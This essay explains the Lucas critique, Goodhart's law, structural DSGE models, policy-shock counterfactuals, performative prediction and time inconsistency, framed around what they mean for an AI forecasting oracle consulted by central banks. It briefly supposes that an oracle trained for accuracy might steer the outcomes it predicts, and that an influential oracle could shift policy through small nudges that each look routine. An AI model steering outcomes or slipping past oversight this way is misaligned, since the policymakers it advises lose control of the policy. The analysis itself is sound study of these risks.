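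When people act on an oracle's predictions, they can change both the outcome being predicted and the patterns the oracle learned from. Suppose a central bank begins to consult an oracle about which banks will fail, and lends cash to any bank whose published risk is above 50 percent. The oracle learned from decades in which the central bank chose which banks to rescue in other ways and let many fail. Each published figure can change what depositors do that day, which is the performative effect. Over the following years, depositors also learn that a high figure brings a rescue, so they stop responding to one by withdrawing their money. Bankers learn this too and keep less cash. The old relationship between a bank's accounts and its chance of failure no longer holds, because the central bank, by consulting the oracle, changed the rescue policy that had shaped the oracle's data.

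Announcing a fixed point doesn't solve this second problem. If the oracle estimated how depositors react to forecasts using data from before the rescues, its estimates describe depositors who expected no help. A forecast that would have stayed correct after publication in that period may not stay correct now.

The oracle's accuracy record may give no warning either. In the inflation example, one model could use the line "0.5 × inflation − 1" and another the true relationship with expected inflation. As long as people expect 2 percent, the two models make identical forecasts. Sargent made this point in 1976, as Vansteenberghe recounts, with two models that fitted the data equally well, only one of which would still hold after a change of rule. Stricter scoring would not help to choose between them.

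### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, made a related observation in 1975 while discussing attempts to control the money supply. He said a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Goodhart's law is broader than the Lucas critique because it covers correlations that break down for any reason. Suppose banks with plenty of cash on the last day of the quarter have rarely failed, so a regulator orders every bank to hold more cash on that day. Banks can game the measure by borrowing cash overnight, which makes them no safer. A correlation can also fail when nobody games anything or changes their expectations. For example, ice cream sales rise in hot weather, but increasing sales with a subsidy won't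 raise the temperature.

The Lucas critique is narrower than Goodhart's law. It says that forecasts break down because people change their behaviour when they expect a different policy. This can happen even where nobody has turned a measure into a target, as with the tax credit. Goodhart's law can separately affect an oracle through its own score, because training it to maximise accuracy may lead it to steer the outcomes it predicts.

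### How much do the coefficients move?

Lucas's argument shows that coefficients can change with policy, but the size of the change is an empirical question. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002; journal version 2005) studied it by simulating an economy in which the critique was true by construction. Households and firms looked ahead and knew the current policy rule. Each simulation covered 30 years under one rule for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, followed by 30 years under another.

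The rules came from published estimates of how the Federal Reserve behaved before and after about 1980. John Taylor, for example, estimated that it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Rudebusch raised some of these numbers to keep the simulated economy stable, but kept the gap between the earlier and later rules about the same.

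He then fitted the kind of model that Lucas had criticised, which predicts output and inflation only from their past values, and tested whether its coefficients had changed at the halfway point. He set the test to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Across 18 combinations of economy, rule change and equation, each simulated 5,000 times, the median rate at which the test detected a change was about 6 percent, and the highest was 15.8 percent. When he roughly doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates, the highest rate rose to about 45 percent. The coefficients also differed little between rules, so he concluded that the critique had mattered only modestly in practice for the policy changes of the period.

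However, Rudebusch left the constants out of his equations. He acknowledged that a lower inflation target would shift them, and called this an obvious case of the Lucas critique. In the Phillips curve example, the slope stays at 0.5 and the whole error comes from the constant, so his design would have missed that error. He also warned that a model that had held up through past policy changes might not be suitable for judging rules outside historical experience.

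Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, also simulated an economy, but found that the critique was quantitatively important. The usual test is whether a fitted relationship stays the same when the variables it depends on start to behave differently. In samples of realistic size, this test could not reliably detect the changes Lindé had built in. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model poorly captured the movements of real economies, and that the equations he tested, for consumption and money demand, were too simple to be of current interest.

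Rudebusch may be right that his own model is more realistic, but in both studies the tests usually failed to find the effect that Lucas described, even though the simulated economies contained it. An oracle's developers therefore couldn't conclude much from a test that found the oracle's coefficients stable in historical data.

The usual remedy is to model people's expectations explicitly, but such models can still describe expectations wrongly, and they have not always been more stable. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) developed tests of whether the parameters in these models that are supposed to be unaffected by policy stay constant when monetary policy changes. In the version published in 2003, they reported that some forward-looking models may be less stable than backward-looking ones that fit the data better.

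### When good policy hides the relationship

A policy rule can also make a real relationship disappear from the data. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees, the heater burns more fuel on cold days but the room temperature never changes. Someone who looked only at fuel use and room temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that heating has no effect.

In 2020 Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro gave an account of this kind for the Phillips curve, which Vansteenberghe sets out. Suppose that a strong economy pushes up inflation, and that a competent central bank offsets every boom or slump in demand before it affects inflation. The inflation that remains comes from cost shocks, such as a jump in oil prices. The bank responds to these by slowing the economy somewhat, so high inflation coincides with low output. In their illustration, a simple regression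 of inflation on the output gap gives a slope of −1/6, although the true slope is positive, because the regression measures the central bank's behaviour instead of how firms set prices.

This could mislead an oracle that learns only to forecast. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that forecasts based on the Phillips curve were no more accurate than assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's. On McLeay and Tenreyro's account, we should expect this result when policy is working. An oracle trained for accuracy on such data might learn to ignore the output gap. That would not make its forecasts less accurate until the central bank asked what would happen if it stopped offsetting booms.

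One way around the problem is to compare regions of the same country, since a national central bank doesn't adjust its policy to each region. Expectations about long-run national policy are also the same in every region, so they cancel out in the comparison. Vansteenberghe reports that Jonathon Hazell and colleagues used this approach for the United States in a 2022 paper. They found that the slope of the Phillips curve was small and had declined only modestly since the 1980s. They attributed most of the sharp fall in inflation in the early 1980s to changing expectations about long-run monetary policy.

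That finding supports the importance of the critique more strongly than the stability tests count against it. If Hazell and colleagues are right, a large change in the American economy came through expectations, which correspond in the worked example to the constant that Rudebusch had set aside. However, their estimate still relies on a model to extend regional results to the whole country.

Vansteenberghe concludes more broadly that economists have repeatedly claimed more for their estimates than the data could support. To judge a new policy, they need a coefficient that would stay the same under it, but they cannot establish this with data from a single policy rule. Data from several rules can show only that the coefficient stayed the same through past changes. Some parts of a policy may never appear in the data. For example, if a government's promise to repay depositors prevents every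 bank run, nobody observes what the government would have done in one.

### Small departures from usual policy

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, the economist Eric Leeper described two common reactions to Lucas. Some economists decided they could no longer analyse policy with models fitted to past data. Others built new models around the decisions of households and firms, and went back to using models to fine-tune the economy. Leeper preferred to ask which parts of a model economists can still trust after an unexpected policy move.

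Leeper and Zha (2003) noted in *Modest policy interventions* that policymakers never follow a rule exactly. People are used to some variation, so a policy move within the normal range gives them no reason to think the rule has changed. Leeper and Zha therefore separated the direct effects of a move, with people's beliefs about the rule held fixed, from the effects of any change in those beliefs. A model fitted to past data captures only the direct effects, so its predictions should be reliable when beliefs don't change.

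To judge whether a move is modest, they divided its direct effect on a variable such as output by the usual size (standard deviation) of such effects. A result close to 2 or above is a warning sign that people may revise their beliefs.

They illustrated the idea with a simulated central bank that could be in either of two regimes, with average money growth of about 3 or 13 percent a year. The public couldn't see the regime and had to infer it from money growth. At the start people were 98 percent sure that they were in the low-growth regime. Leeper and Zha then compared two ways of adding the same total stimulus:

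- **Small and persistent:** a push of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The public's confidence in the low-growth regime fell to 4 percent. By the end, the change in beliefs had lowered output by nearly 4 percent, which cancelled almost all of the direct gain.
- **Large and brief:** a push of eight standard deviations a month for four months. People quickly became almost certain that the regime had changed, but they returned to their old belief when the pushes stopped. After four years, little of the effect of their changed beliefs remained.

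The persistent policy damaged the model's predictions more because a run of 48 pushes in the same direction would almost never happen by chance. The result also depends on how different the alternative regime is. When Leeper and Zha used two regimes closer to those in American data, with money growth of about 6 and 9 percent, the same persistent policy left people's beliefs unchanged.

Their real examples show that a modest move can still have large consequences. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 8.20 percent and the economy was weakening. Raising the rate to 8.70 percent in October and 8.95 percent for the next three months would have been modest by their measure, with scores between -1.5 and 1.5. Yet in their model, the chance of negative growth in 1991 was 53 percent under this policy, compared with 27 percent under the path the Federal Reserve actually took.

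Keeping the rate at 8.20 percent for four years, by contrast, gave a score of about −7 for output. The Federal Reserve normally changed the rate as the economy changed, so holding it still for that long would have been a radical departure from its usual behaviour, even though it might look like the most cautious choice.

An oracle with little influence should still give useful forecasts. If a central bank consults it occasionally, weighs its advice against other opinions and keeps its policy within the normal range, people have no reason to behave differently, so the relationships in the oracle's data should hold well enough for its next answer.

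An oracle with much influence, however, could change policy without ever recommending anything dramatic. Suppose that every month it advises a slightly lower interest rate than the bank would have chosen, and the bank follows the advice. Each decision would look like normal variation, but together they would amount to a new policy rule, like the small monthly pushes in the simulation. Anyone checking whether the advice is modest would therefore need to look at the whole series of decisions. The same problem could arise if thousands of lenders each made a small change on the advice of the same oracle, because borrowers would face a new policy across the whole market.

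Asking for the best policy, instead of the likely effect of a small change, makes large departures from past policy more likely. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the best path for American interest rates over eight quarters from the start of 2006. In one version, the central bank had to surprise the public every quarter to follow the path. The surprises were large for several quarters in a row, which made it less believable that people would keep being surprised. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that the method is sensible only for modest policies over short horizons.

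Leeper and Zha considered whether policymakers' use of their procedure would change people's beliefs about the policy rule. They checked the Federal Reserve's decisions of early 1994 and found no sign of such a change. But those decisions were close to the Fed's usual practice, with scores of about half a standard deviation or less. The check therefore gives little reassurance about the kind of oracle most worth consulting, one whose advice regularly differs from what the central bank would otherwise have done.

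## Does a model of unchanging causes solve the problem?

After Lucas, many economists tried to build models only from things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's preferences and firms' technology. An oracle with such a model could, in principle, predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. The design of the Scientist AI, whose world model is meant to explain data by their causes, relies on a similar hope. The approach works if the causes stay the same, but that is hard to establish.

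### Autonomous relationships

The idea is older than Lucas's critique. Haavelmo illustrated it with a car in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. The driver can use this relationship to choose a speed, but it no longer holds on a hill or when part of the engine wears out, whereas the physical laws that govern the engine still do. Haavelmo called a relationship *autonomous* to the extent that it stays the same when other parts of the system change. Economists call a relationship *policy-invariant* if it holds when policy changes.

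In *Econometric Approach to Causality*, Heckman and Pinto (2023) call a function from inputs to outcomes autonomous if changing the inputs does not change the function. In the equation y = α + βx, for example, α and β must stay the same when someone changes x.

This is easy to confuse with a stable correlation, and good economists have done so. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, records a discussion in which Haavelmo said that a parameter might carry over to a new economic regime even though the expected value of y for a given x did not. A reply in the volume called this unclear and probably mistaken, since the equation seemed to give only that expected value.

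The thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees shows why Haavelmo was right. Suppose each unit of fuel makes the room 2 degrees warmer than the air outside. While the thermostat works, the expected room temperature is 20 degrees for any amount of fuel. If someone disconnects it and burns 5 units every day, the room will be 10 degrees warmer than outside. Each unit of fuel still adds 2 degrees, but the expected room temperature at 5 units now depends on the outside temperature instead of staying at 20 degrees.

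In *Interview with James Heckman*, Heckman traces this line of work from Ragnar Frisch to his student Haavelmo and then to Jacob Marschak, who once led the Cowles Commission, a research group at the University of Chicago. The Cowles economists tried to estimate *structural parameters*, which describe how one group, such as buyers or sellers, behaves. Marschak noticed that answering a policy question may require only some combination of these parameters. Vansteenberghe quotes Heckman's later remark that such combinations are often much easier to identify than the individual parameters.

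### Solving the model again

*Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models are the modern successors to the Cowles models. They are artificial economies with random shocks, in which households and firms plan ahead and supply matches demand in every market. Their "deep" parameters describe preferences and technology, such as how much households value consumption next year compared with this year. The policy rule is a separate equation, so an economist can replace it and keep the rest.

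A small example shows the method. Suppose an oil shock would push inflation 7 points above its target this year and 4 points above it next year if the central bank did nothing. Interest rates are measured in points above their normal level, and

- inflation above target this year = 7 − rate this year − expected rate next year
- inflation above target next year = 4 − rate next year.

The expected rate matters because firms that foresee weak demand next year hold their prices down this year. Under the old rule, the bank raises the rate by 1 point for each point of inflation above target. Next year's excess inflation is then 2 points, because a 2-point rate increase lowers it from 4 (4 − 2 = 2). This year's is 2.5 points, because a 2.5-point increase this year and the expected 2-point increase next year lower it from 7 (7 − 2.5 − 2 = 2.5).

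Suppose the bank announces that it will respond with 3 points instead of 1. The economist keeps both equations, puts in the new rule and solves again. Next year's rate is 3, and excess inflation is 4 − 3 = 1 point. People who understand the new rule expect that rate, so this year's excess inflation is 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 point.

Replacing the rule without solving again for expectations gives a wrong answer. If people still expected a rate of 2 next year, this year's excess inflation would be 1.25 points. A model fitted only to how inflation followed past oil shocks would do worse and still predict 2.5.

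### A benchmark for machine learning

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, a paper from July, applies this argument to *world models*, which are internal models that an AI agent uses to simulate the results of its actions. Xu writes the economy as

next state = G(current state, action under the policy rule, shock).

A system that has learned G can insert a new rule and predict correctly. A black box fitted to data from one rule has learned G and that rule as a single function and cannot separate them. Its error under a new rule is the difference between G's outputs for the new action and the old one.

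Xu adds that this holds exactly only for things the past has already fixed, such as the stock of machines. Prices and spending depend on what people expect of future policy, so for them G changes with the rule. In the oil example, a system that learned G under the old rule and then inserted the new rule would predict 1.25 points, because its G would still contain the old expectations. Someone has to solve the structural model again to get 1 point.

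To measure the problem, Xu built DSGE-Gym, a benchmark of eight simulated economies. They range from a textbook model with 11 variables to the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, with 230. Five kinds of learner, from linear regression to transformers (the design behind today's language models), had to predict each economy's next state from its current state and the coming shocks. Xu first trained them on data from one policy rule and tested them on another. He then trained them again on the same amount of data, drawn from many rules and from unusually large shocks.

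The table gives the lowest and highest error among the five learners under the new rule. Xu scales errors by how much each variable normally varies.

| Change of policy | Trained on one rule | Trained on many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69–2.91 | 0.02–0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefits | 3.35–5.68 | 0.02–0.36 |
| A carbon tax | 4.56–6.91 | 0.09–0.31 |
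| Lower cost of founding a firm | 12.90–18.88 | 0.03–0.72 |
| Central bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19–0.21 | 0.06–0.14 |
| The same change in the 230-variable model | 0.09–0.19 | 0.03–0.42 |

For comparison, the learners' errors in the first economy under the old rule had been only about 0.004 to 0.08.

The errors were largest when the new policy moved the economy into a state it had never been in. Cheaper entry, for instance, raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. A stricter central bank keeps the economy closer to its usual state, and the learners' errors there were fairly small even without examples. Lucas's followers have discussed this kind of policy change most, and the small errors are consistent with Rudebusch's finding that such changes barely altered his fitted equations.

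The right-hand column is weaker evidence for economic theory than it looks. The tested rule fell within the range of the many rules in the training data, so the learners did not have to work out the effects of an unfamiliar policy. Xu also hasn't yet compared DSGE data with equally varied data from a source without economic structure, so the gain could come from the variety alone. The same artificial economy also generated both the training data and the correct answers. Xu warns that if a real economy differs from the model, the extra data can make a learner confidently wrong.

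### Are the deep parameters stable?

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez examined this question using American data in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007). They estimated a DSGE model while letting some of its parameters drift over time. The parameters for how often firms and households adjust their prices and wages drifted with inflation. We would expect this if firms change prices more often when inflation is high. The frequency of price changes would then be a decision that depends on policy, although the model treats it as fixed.

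A model's parameters can also shift when nobody's preferences have changed. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide (2013) simulated an economy of many different households under several tax and spending policies, then fitted a model with one typical household to the results. Each simulated household had stable preferences, but the policy changed which households worked and how much they saved, so the typical household's estimated preferences and technology changed too. The resulting errors in the model's policy predictions were large compared with its own margin of error.

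Even a stable parameter is little use if nobody can measure it. Vansteenberghe reports that in 2009 Frank Kleibergen and Sophocles Mavroeidis estimated how rarely firms change their prices, using a method that stays valid when the data are uninformative. The range of values consistent with the evidence had no upper limit.

Assumptions about individual behaviour cause similar trouble in machine learning. Some models of how people respond to a classifier assume that everyone adjusts perfectly to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues showing that the stable models predicted under this assumption no longer exist if some people don't respond strategically. This makes those predictions a poor basis for advice.

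Assuming a wrong structure for people's reactions can still be better than assuming none. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report a 2024 result by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic on choosing a model when predictions change the data. If the assumed form is wrong, it leaves a permanent error, but the rest of the error shrinks quickly as data accumulate. Methods that assume almost nothing avoid this permanent error, but their error shrinks extremely slowly when the model has many parameters. When data are scarce, a roughly correct form therefore gives a smaller total error than assuming almost nothing.

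However, Xu found a case in which a black box was more accurate than a model with approximately the right structure. For very large shocks, a small neural network trained on ordinary data had an error of about 0.37, compared with about 0.80 for a linearised version of the true model.

Christopher Sims objected to the structural programme on broader grounds. In 1980 he argued that economists often assumed a variable had no effect in an equation because they needed the assumption to get an estimate, not because they had reason to believe it. In 1982 he added that permanent changes in policy rules are rare and that governments mostly choose actions the public already thought possible. If so, the effects of past actions are a reasonable guide to the effects of the next one, as Leeper and Zha later argued for modest policy changes.

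### Predicting a new rule from measured shocks

Sims's approach led to a way of predicting a new rule's effects without modeling the whole economy. It uses *policy shocks*, which are moves that the central bank's usual rule doesn't explain. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) proved that under certain conditions the measured effects of such shocks are enough to predict the new rule's effects.

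In the oil example, suppose an economist knows neither equation but has measured what happened under the old rule after an oil shock, after a surprise rise in the current rate, and after an announcement that next year's rate would be higher than the rule implied. She looks for the mix of surprise and announcement that makes the rate equal to three times excess inflation in both years. She finds that it is a deviation of 2 points from the old rule in each year, both made known at the start.

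| Effect | Rate this year | Inflation this year | Rate next year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Surprise deviation of 2 points now | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation of 2 points announced for next year | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The total exactly matches the structural model's result for the new rule. Firms and households react the same way to the interest rates they expect, whether those rates come from a new rule or from deviations from the old one.

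An earlier method by Sims and Tao Zha used only surprises in the current rate, with a new one each year. In this example it gives excess inflation of 1.25 points this year, because people still expect the old rule to return. McKay and Wolf avoid that error by having the whole path announced at the start.

McKay and Wolf's proof needs two assumptions. The economy must respond in proportion to shocks, and policy must affect people only through the path of interest rates they expect. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models meet the second assumption, including some in which households differ widely and some in which people are not fully rational. It fails when people use the central bank's moves to infer something the bank knows and they don't. McKay and Wolf's example is Lucas's own 1972 model, in which people have to infer what is happening from limited information. Their method is also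 unsuited to changes in the inflation target, such as the move from 2 to 6 percent in the Phillips curve example.

So the Lucas critique remains unresolved. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes a closely related result as "a scope condition rather than a resolution" of the critique. This also seems to describe McKay and Wolf's theorem, which identifies a class of economies and policy changes for which the critique is not a problem.

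Another obstacle is that matching any path of interest rates over, say, 20 quarters takes 20 different kinds of shock, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to the new rule. Using two well-known series of monetary shocks, they studied how a shock to investment would affect the economy under five alternative policies. They could approximate four of the five closely, but not a fixed interest rate.

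Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that the existing evidence is mostly about short-lived changes in interest rates. In the oil example, the economist would have the second row of the table but not the third. She would need a structural model to fill in the third row, and models that agree on the second row can disagree on the third. For example, if firms ignored next year's rate, a surprise now would have the same effect as before, but the announcement would not affect this year's inflation.

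Caravello and colleagues tested how much this matters in three cases. In two of them, the post-war business cycle and the Great Recession without a lower limit on interest rates, measured shocks alone gave nearly the same answers as shocks combined with a model. In the third, the inflation that began in 2021, the effects of interest rates far in the future mattered a great deal because the researchers forecast that inflation would last. In models with conventional expectations, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation with little short-run loss of output by promising higher rates later. In models where firms give little weight to the distant future, such promises were ineffective. Both kinds of model fit the evidence on short-lived changes. Whether the model had one typical household or many different ones hardly mattered.

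An oracle in the Federal Reserve's position in 2021 would therefore have had to judge how firms form expectations, and the data on past policy shocks would not have settled that question.

When policymakers know a policy's effects only roughly, they usually take the best estimate of each effect and calculate the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Kitagawa and Martinalli compared this practice with a Bayesian rule, which weighs all the plausible values. They did so for policies that people don't anticipate and for policies announced in advance, using McKay and Wolf's approach for the announced ones.

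In simulations, the Bayesian rule had lower expected losses than the usual practice in at least 95 percent of the plausible economies tested. The usual practice's median *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policymaker who knew the true effects, was almost eight times that of the Bayesian rule for unanticipated policies and three times for announced ones. For American interest rates at the start of 2006, the Bayesian rule recommended an initial rise and then some easing in every version, while the usual practice gave advice that changed direction depending on whether the policy was announced. An oracle that reports only its single best estimate of each effect can lead policymakers to make the same mistake.

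### Measuring the effect of a prediction

A published forecast can be treated like a policy shock, as an intervention whose effect someone can try to measure. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when past data reveal that effect. They wanted the average outcome for a case with known features x if someone set the prediction to any chosen value ŷ, which they wrote as

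M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

The "do" means that the prediction is set from outside instead of observed. For a single case, M is the reaction function. It is autonomous in Haavelmo's sense because, in their model, it stays the same when the owner replaces one predictor with another, while the ordinary relationship between features and outcomes changes.

An accurate oracle can hide its own influence. Suppose economists score each bank's weakness x, and the chance of a run in percent is

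chance = 2x + 0.5 × published forecast.

The newspaper always prints 4x. For a bank with a weakness of 10, it prints 40 percent, and the chance is 20 + 20 = 40 percent. Every forecast is correct, but the records would look the same if the chance were simply 4x and forecasts had no effect. The two explanations give different chances only when the newspaper prints something other than 4x. With a forecast of zero for the same bank, the chance would be 20 percent if forecasts have an effect and 40 percent if they don't.

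Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If each set of features always leads to the same prediction, past data cannot identify the effect of the prediction without further assumptions. They found three situations in which the data can:

- **Random variation in the forecast.** If the newspaper adds a little noise to its figures, similar banks get different forecasts, and any difference in their fates reveals the effect. Small noise shows only the effect of small changes.
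- **A complicated predictor in a simpler world.** If weakness itself affects runs along a straight line but the newspaper's formula is curved, any curve in the outcomes must come from the forecasts.
- **Forecasts in categories.** If the newspaper prints only "safe" or "at risk", researchers can compare banks just above and just below the cut-off, which are nearly identical apart from the label.

The second and third also require the effects of the features and the forecast to add together instead of interacting. Without that assumption, the comparison in the third is informative only near the cut-off.

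These results were tested on American census data with simulated effects of prediction. When the predictions were a fixed function of the features, treating them as an extra input made a model worse at forecasting outcomes under a new predictor. In each of the three favourable situations, doing so made the model much more reliable. The method requires the owner to have recorded the old system's predictions as they were made, which is easy but can't be done later.

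In 2023, Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo showed that choosing the best predictor from a simple family doesn't require learning the full effect of predictions, provided the data come from a randomised predictor. The same year, Perdomo and colleagues used recorded predictions to test whether Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout had an effect. A useful warning should make itself less accurate by helping to prevent the dropout it predicts.

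These methods suit schools and lenders, which make thousands of separate predictions. They are harder to use for a public forecast of inflation or a bank run, because everyone reads the same number and there may be only one observation per quarter. Randomising is also hard to defend when a few points of noise could start a run. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that current rules prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random for such a study.

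Some questions can be answered without a causal model. In *Predictive economics*, Pereira (2025) argues that accurate prediction is a worthwhile aim in itself, and gives examples such as choosing which tax returns to audit. He accepts that the Lucas critique still applies if people adapt to a new regime. Taxpayers who learn how the auditor's model selects returns may well adapt.

### The oracle's answer as a cause

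A model of bank runs that describes depositors, loans and the central bank perfectly but leaves out the newspaper will fail once the newspaper starts publishing an influential forecast, because the forecast becomes one of the causes of a run. A correct structural model must include the oracle's answer as an input. Solving that model for every figure the newspaper could print gives the reaction function.

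If the oracle also adjusts its answer to the outcome it expects, the forecast and the outcome determine each other, as price and quantity do in a market. Heckman and Pinto (2013) point out in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* that the causal diagrams now common in statistics, whose arrows never form a loop, generally cannot represent this kind of mutual causation, although Haavelmo's systems of equations can.

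Depositors may also react to how the oracle chooses its answers. Suppose they learn that the newspaper always prints the lowest figure that would prove correct, to keep people calm. A forecast of 10 percent would then tell them less about the bank, and it might no longer reassure them. The oracle's way of answering works like a policy rule, and changing it can change the reaction function. The economist would have to solve the model again for each way of answering, as she did for each interest-rate rule.

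Even if she does all this correctly, she may arrive at a reaction function with several fixed points, like the newspaper's, and she can't tell from her model which one to print. McKay and Wolf's method has a similar problem when a new rule allows several outcomes. It finds one that is consistent with the rule, but the others could still happen.

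## What did economists learn when their advice became part of the economy?

Economists' models after Lucas described households, firms and the central bank, but usually left out the economists who advised it. If policymakers follow advice, the advice helps determine policy, and people who expect it will adjust in advance. Economists therefore had to work out what their own theories implied about giving advice and publishing forecasts. Most of what they found applies equally to an oracle that policymakers trust.

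### The adviser's paradox

Christopher Sims and Thomas Sargent debated this problem in papers from 1982 and 1984. Suppose an economist fits a model to thirty years of data, assuming that everyone in the model acted sensibly given what they knew. If that includes the central bank, the bank was already following the best policy for its aims, and she has nothing to recommend. If she assumes instead that the bank followed a poor rule and will adopt a better one because of her advice, her estimates rest on the assumption that people in those thirty years never expected such a change.

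For example, suppose a central bank has been raising interest rates by 1 point for each point of inflation, and an economist recommends 3 points. If firms saw a one in five chance that the bank would soon take such advice, they were preparing for an average response of 1.4 points (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). If her model assumes they expected 1 point, she will misread their behaviour, and her prediction for the new rule will be wrong.

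O'Flaherty and Bhagwati discuss a related puzzle, the "determinacy paradox". If political and economic forces already determine what a government will do, telling it to lower tariffs is as pointless as telling a monopolist to lower prices. They note that, unlike the Lucas critique, this paradox is about advice the government would never take.

Neither argument rules out all useful advice. A central bank that does its best with what it knows can still benefit from hearing that oil prices are about to rise. Sims defended this kind of advice. In *Monetary Policy Models*, he recalled that many economists took the Lucas critique to mean that they had nothing useful to say about month-to-month decisions and should study only the choice of rules. In *Are forecasting models usable for policy analysis?*, he argued that they are. Any model used for decisions needs some doubtful causal assumptions,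 he said, and statistical forecasting models at least let economists measure the resulting uncertainty.

The paradox is therefore most serious when an oracle is new or recommends a new rule. If a central bank has consulted the same oracle every month for ten years, people already expect it to do so, and the data from those years, unlike data from before the oracle arrived, reflect that expectation.

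### When the best decision each day makes a bad policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can get a poor result by making the best available decision at every date, even if it understands the economy and everyone agrees on its aims. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) explains that this was surprising because the problem arises even when all households are identical, with no greedy despot or conflicting interests to blame.

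One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. People would stay away if they believed the government would never pay for dams there. But once the houses exist, the government's best decision is to build the dams. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense. Patents are similar, because once someone has invented a drug, letting every firm copy it is best for the public, but firms that expected this would develop fewer new drugs.

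This problem is called *time inconsistency*, because the plan that is best at the start stops being best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. To put numbers on it, suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

and that the central bank wants to minimise a penalty equal to unemployment squared plus inflation squared. The table shows the bank's best choice for three levels of expected inflation.

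| Expected inflation | Best choice of inflation | Unemployment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 4% | 20 |
| 2% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 28.8 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% | 31.25 |

The first row cannot last, because people who know how the bank makes its decisions will not keep expecting zero inflation. Their expectations are correct only in the last row, where unemployment is back at 5 percent. The bank would be better off if it had to keep inflation at zero and people believed that it would, because unemployment would still be 5 percent but the penalty would be only 25.

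Kydland and Prescott stressed that the problem arises even when the policymaker takes full account of how each decision affects the future. It arises because people have already acted on what they expected the decision to be.

They also considered economists who re-estimate their model after every policy change and choose the best policy again. In most of their examples, this process settled on a worse policy than the best rule. In some, it never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable. Retraining a machine learning model on data that it has changed can fail in the same two ways.

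A central bank can sometimes escape the problem by caring about its reputation. If one burst of inflation would lead people to expect high inflation for years, the bank has a good reason to avoid it. Sargent notes in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* that a bad reputation can also sustain itself. If people firmly expect high inflation, keeping inflation low may do more harm than giving them what they expect. Some economists think that Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, believed he was in this position.

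Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, answered more simply that a sensible central bank does not try to push unemployment below its natural rate. In the example, if the penalty depends on how far unemployment is from 5 percent instead of from zero, a bank facing expected inflation of zero will choose zero inflation. This works for inflation but not for the flood plain, where the government's aims were already reasonable.

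If officials ask an oracle each day for that day's best decision, it will recommend building the dams. The town would end up on the flood plain even if the oracle were accurate and had no goals of its own. To avoid this, officials would have to ask it to compare rules, such as always or never paying for flood defences, and then keep to the rule they chose.

### A wrong model that fits all the data

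In the inflation example, the central bank understood how expectations work. If it did not, and believed that lower inflation always means higher unemployment, could it discover its mistake from its own data?

Sargent (2008), in *Evolution and Intelligent Design*, explains why they might not. Suppose people expect inflation of 2.5 percent, and the bank aims for 2.5 percent but misses by up to a point either way. When inflation is 3.5 percent, unemployment is 4.5 percent, and when inflation is 1.5 percent, unemployment is 5.5 percent. A line fits all these points exactly:

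unemployment = 6.25 − 0.5 × inflation.

If the bank uses this line to minimise its penalty, it will choose inflation of 2.5 percent, which produces more data on the same line. Sargent calls this a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The model correctly predicts what happens under the policy it recommends, but can be wrong about what would happen under any other. Here it implies that unemployment would stay at 6.25 percent if inflation were zero, but it would actually be 5 percent once people expected zero inflation.

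A short experiment would make things worse. If the bank cut inflation to zero for a few months while people still expected 2.5 percent, unemployment would rise to exactly 6.25 percent, and the bank would take this as proof that its model was right.

Better statistics would not help much either. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), Sargent said that people with a slightly wrong forecasting method could take a very long time to notice, but a sufficiently flexible method would eventually remove the error. That applies to forecasts of what happens under the current policy. In this example those forecasts have no such error, so a neural network trained on the same data would learn the same line.

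Sargent points out that a household or small firm can safely hold wrong beliefs about situations that never arise, but a government cannot, because it chooses policy by comparing what would happen under each option. An oracle whose advice moves a whole economy cannot safely hold such beliefs either.

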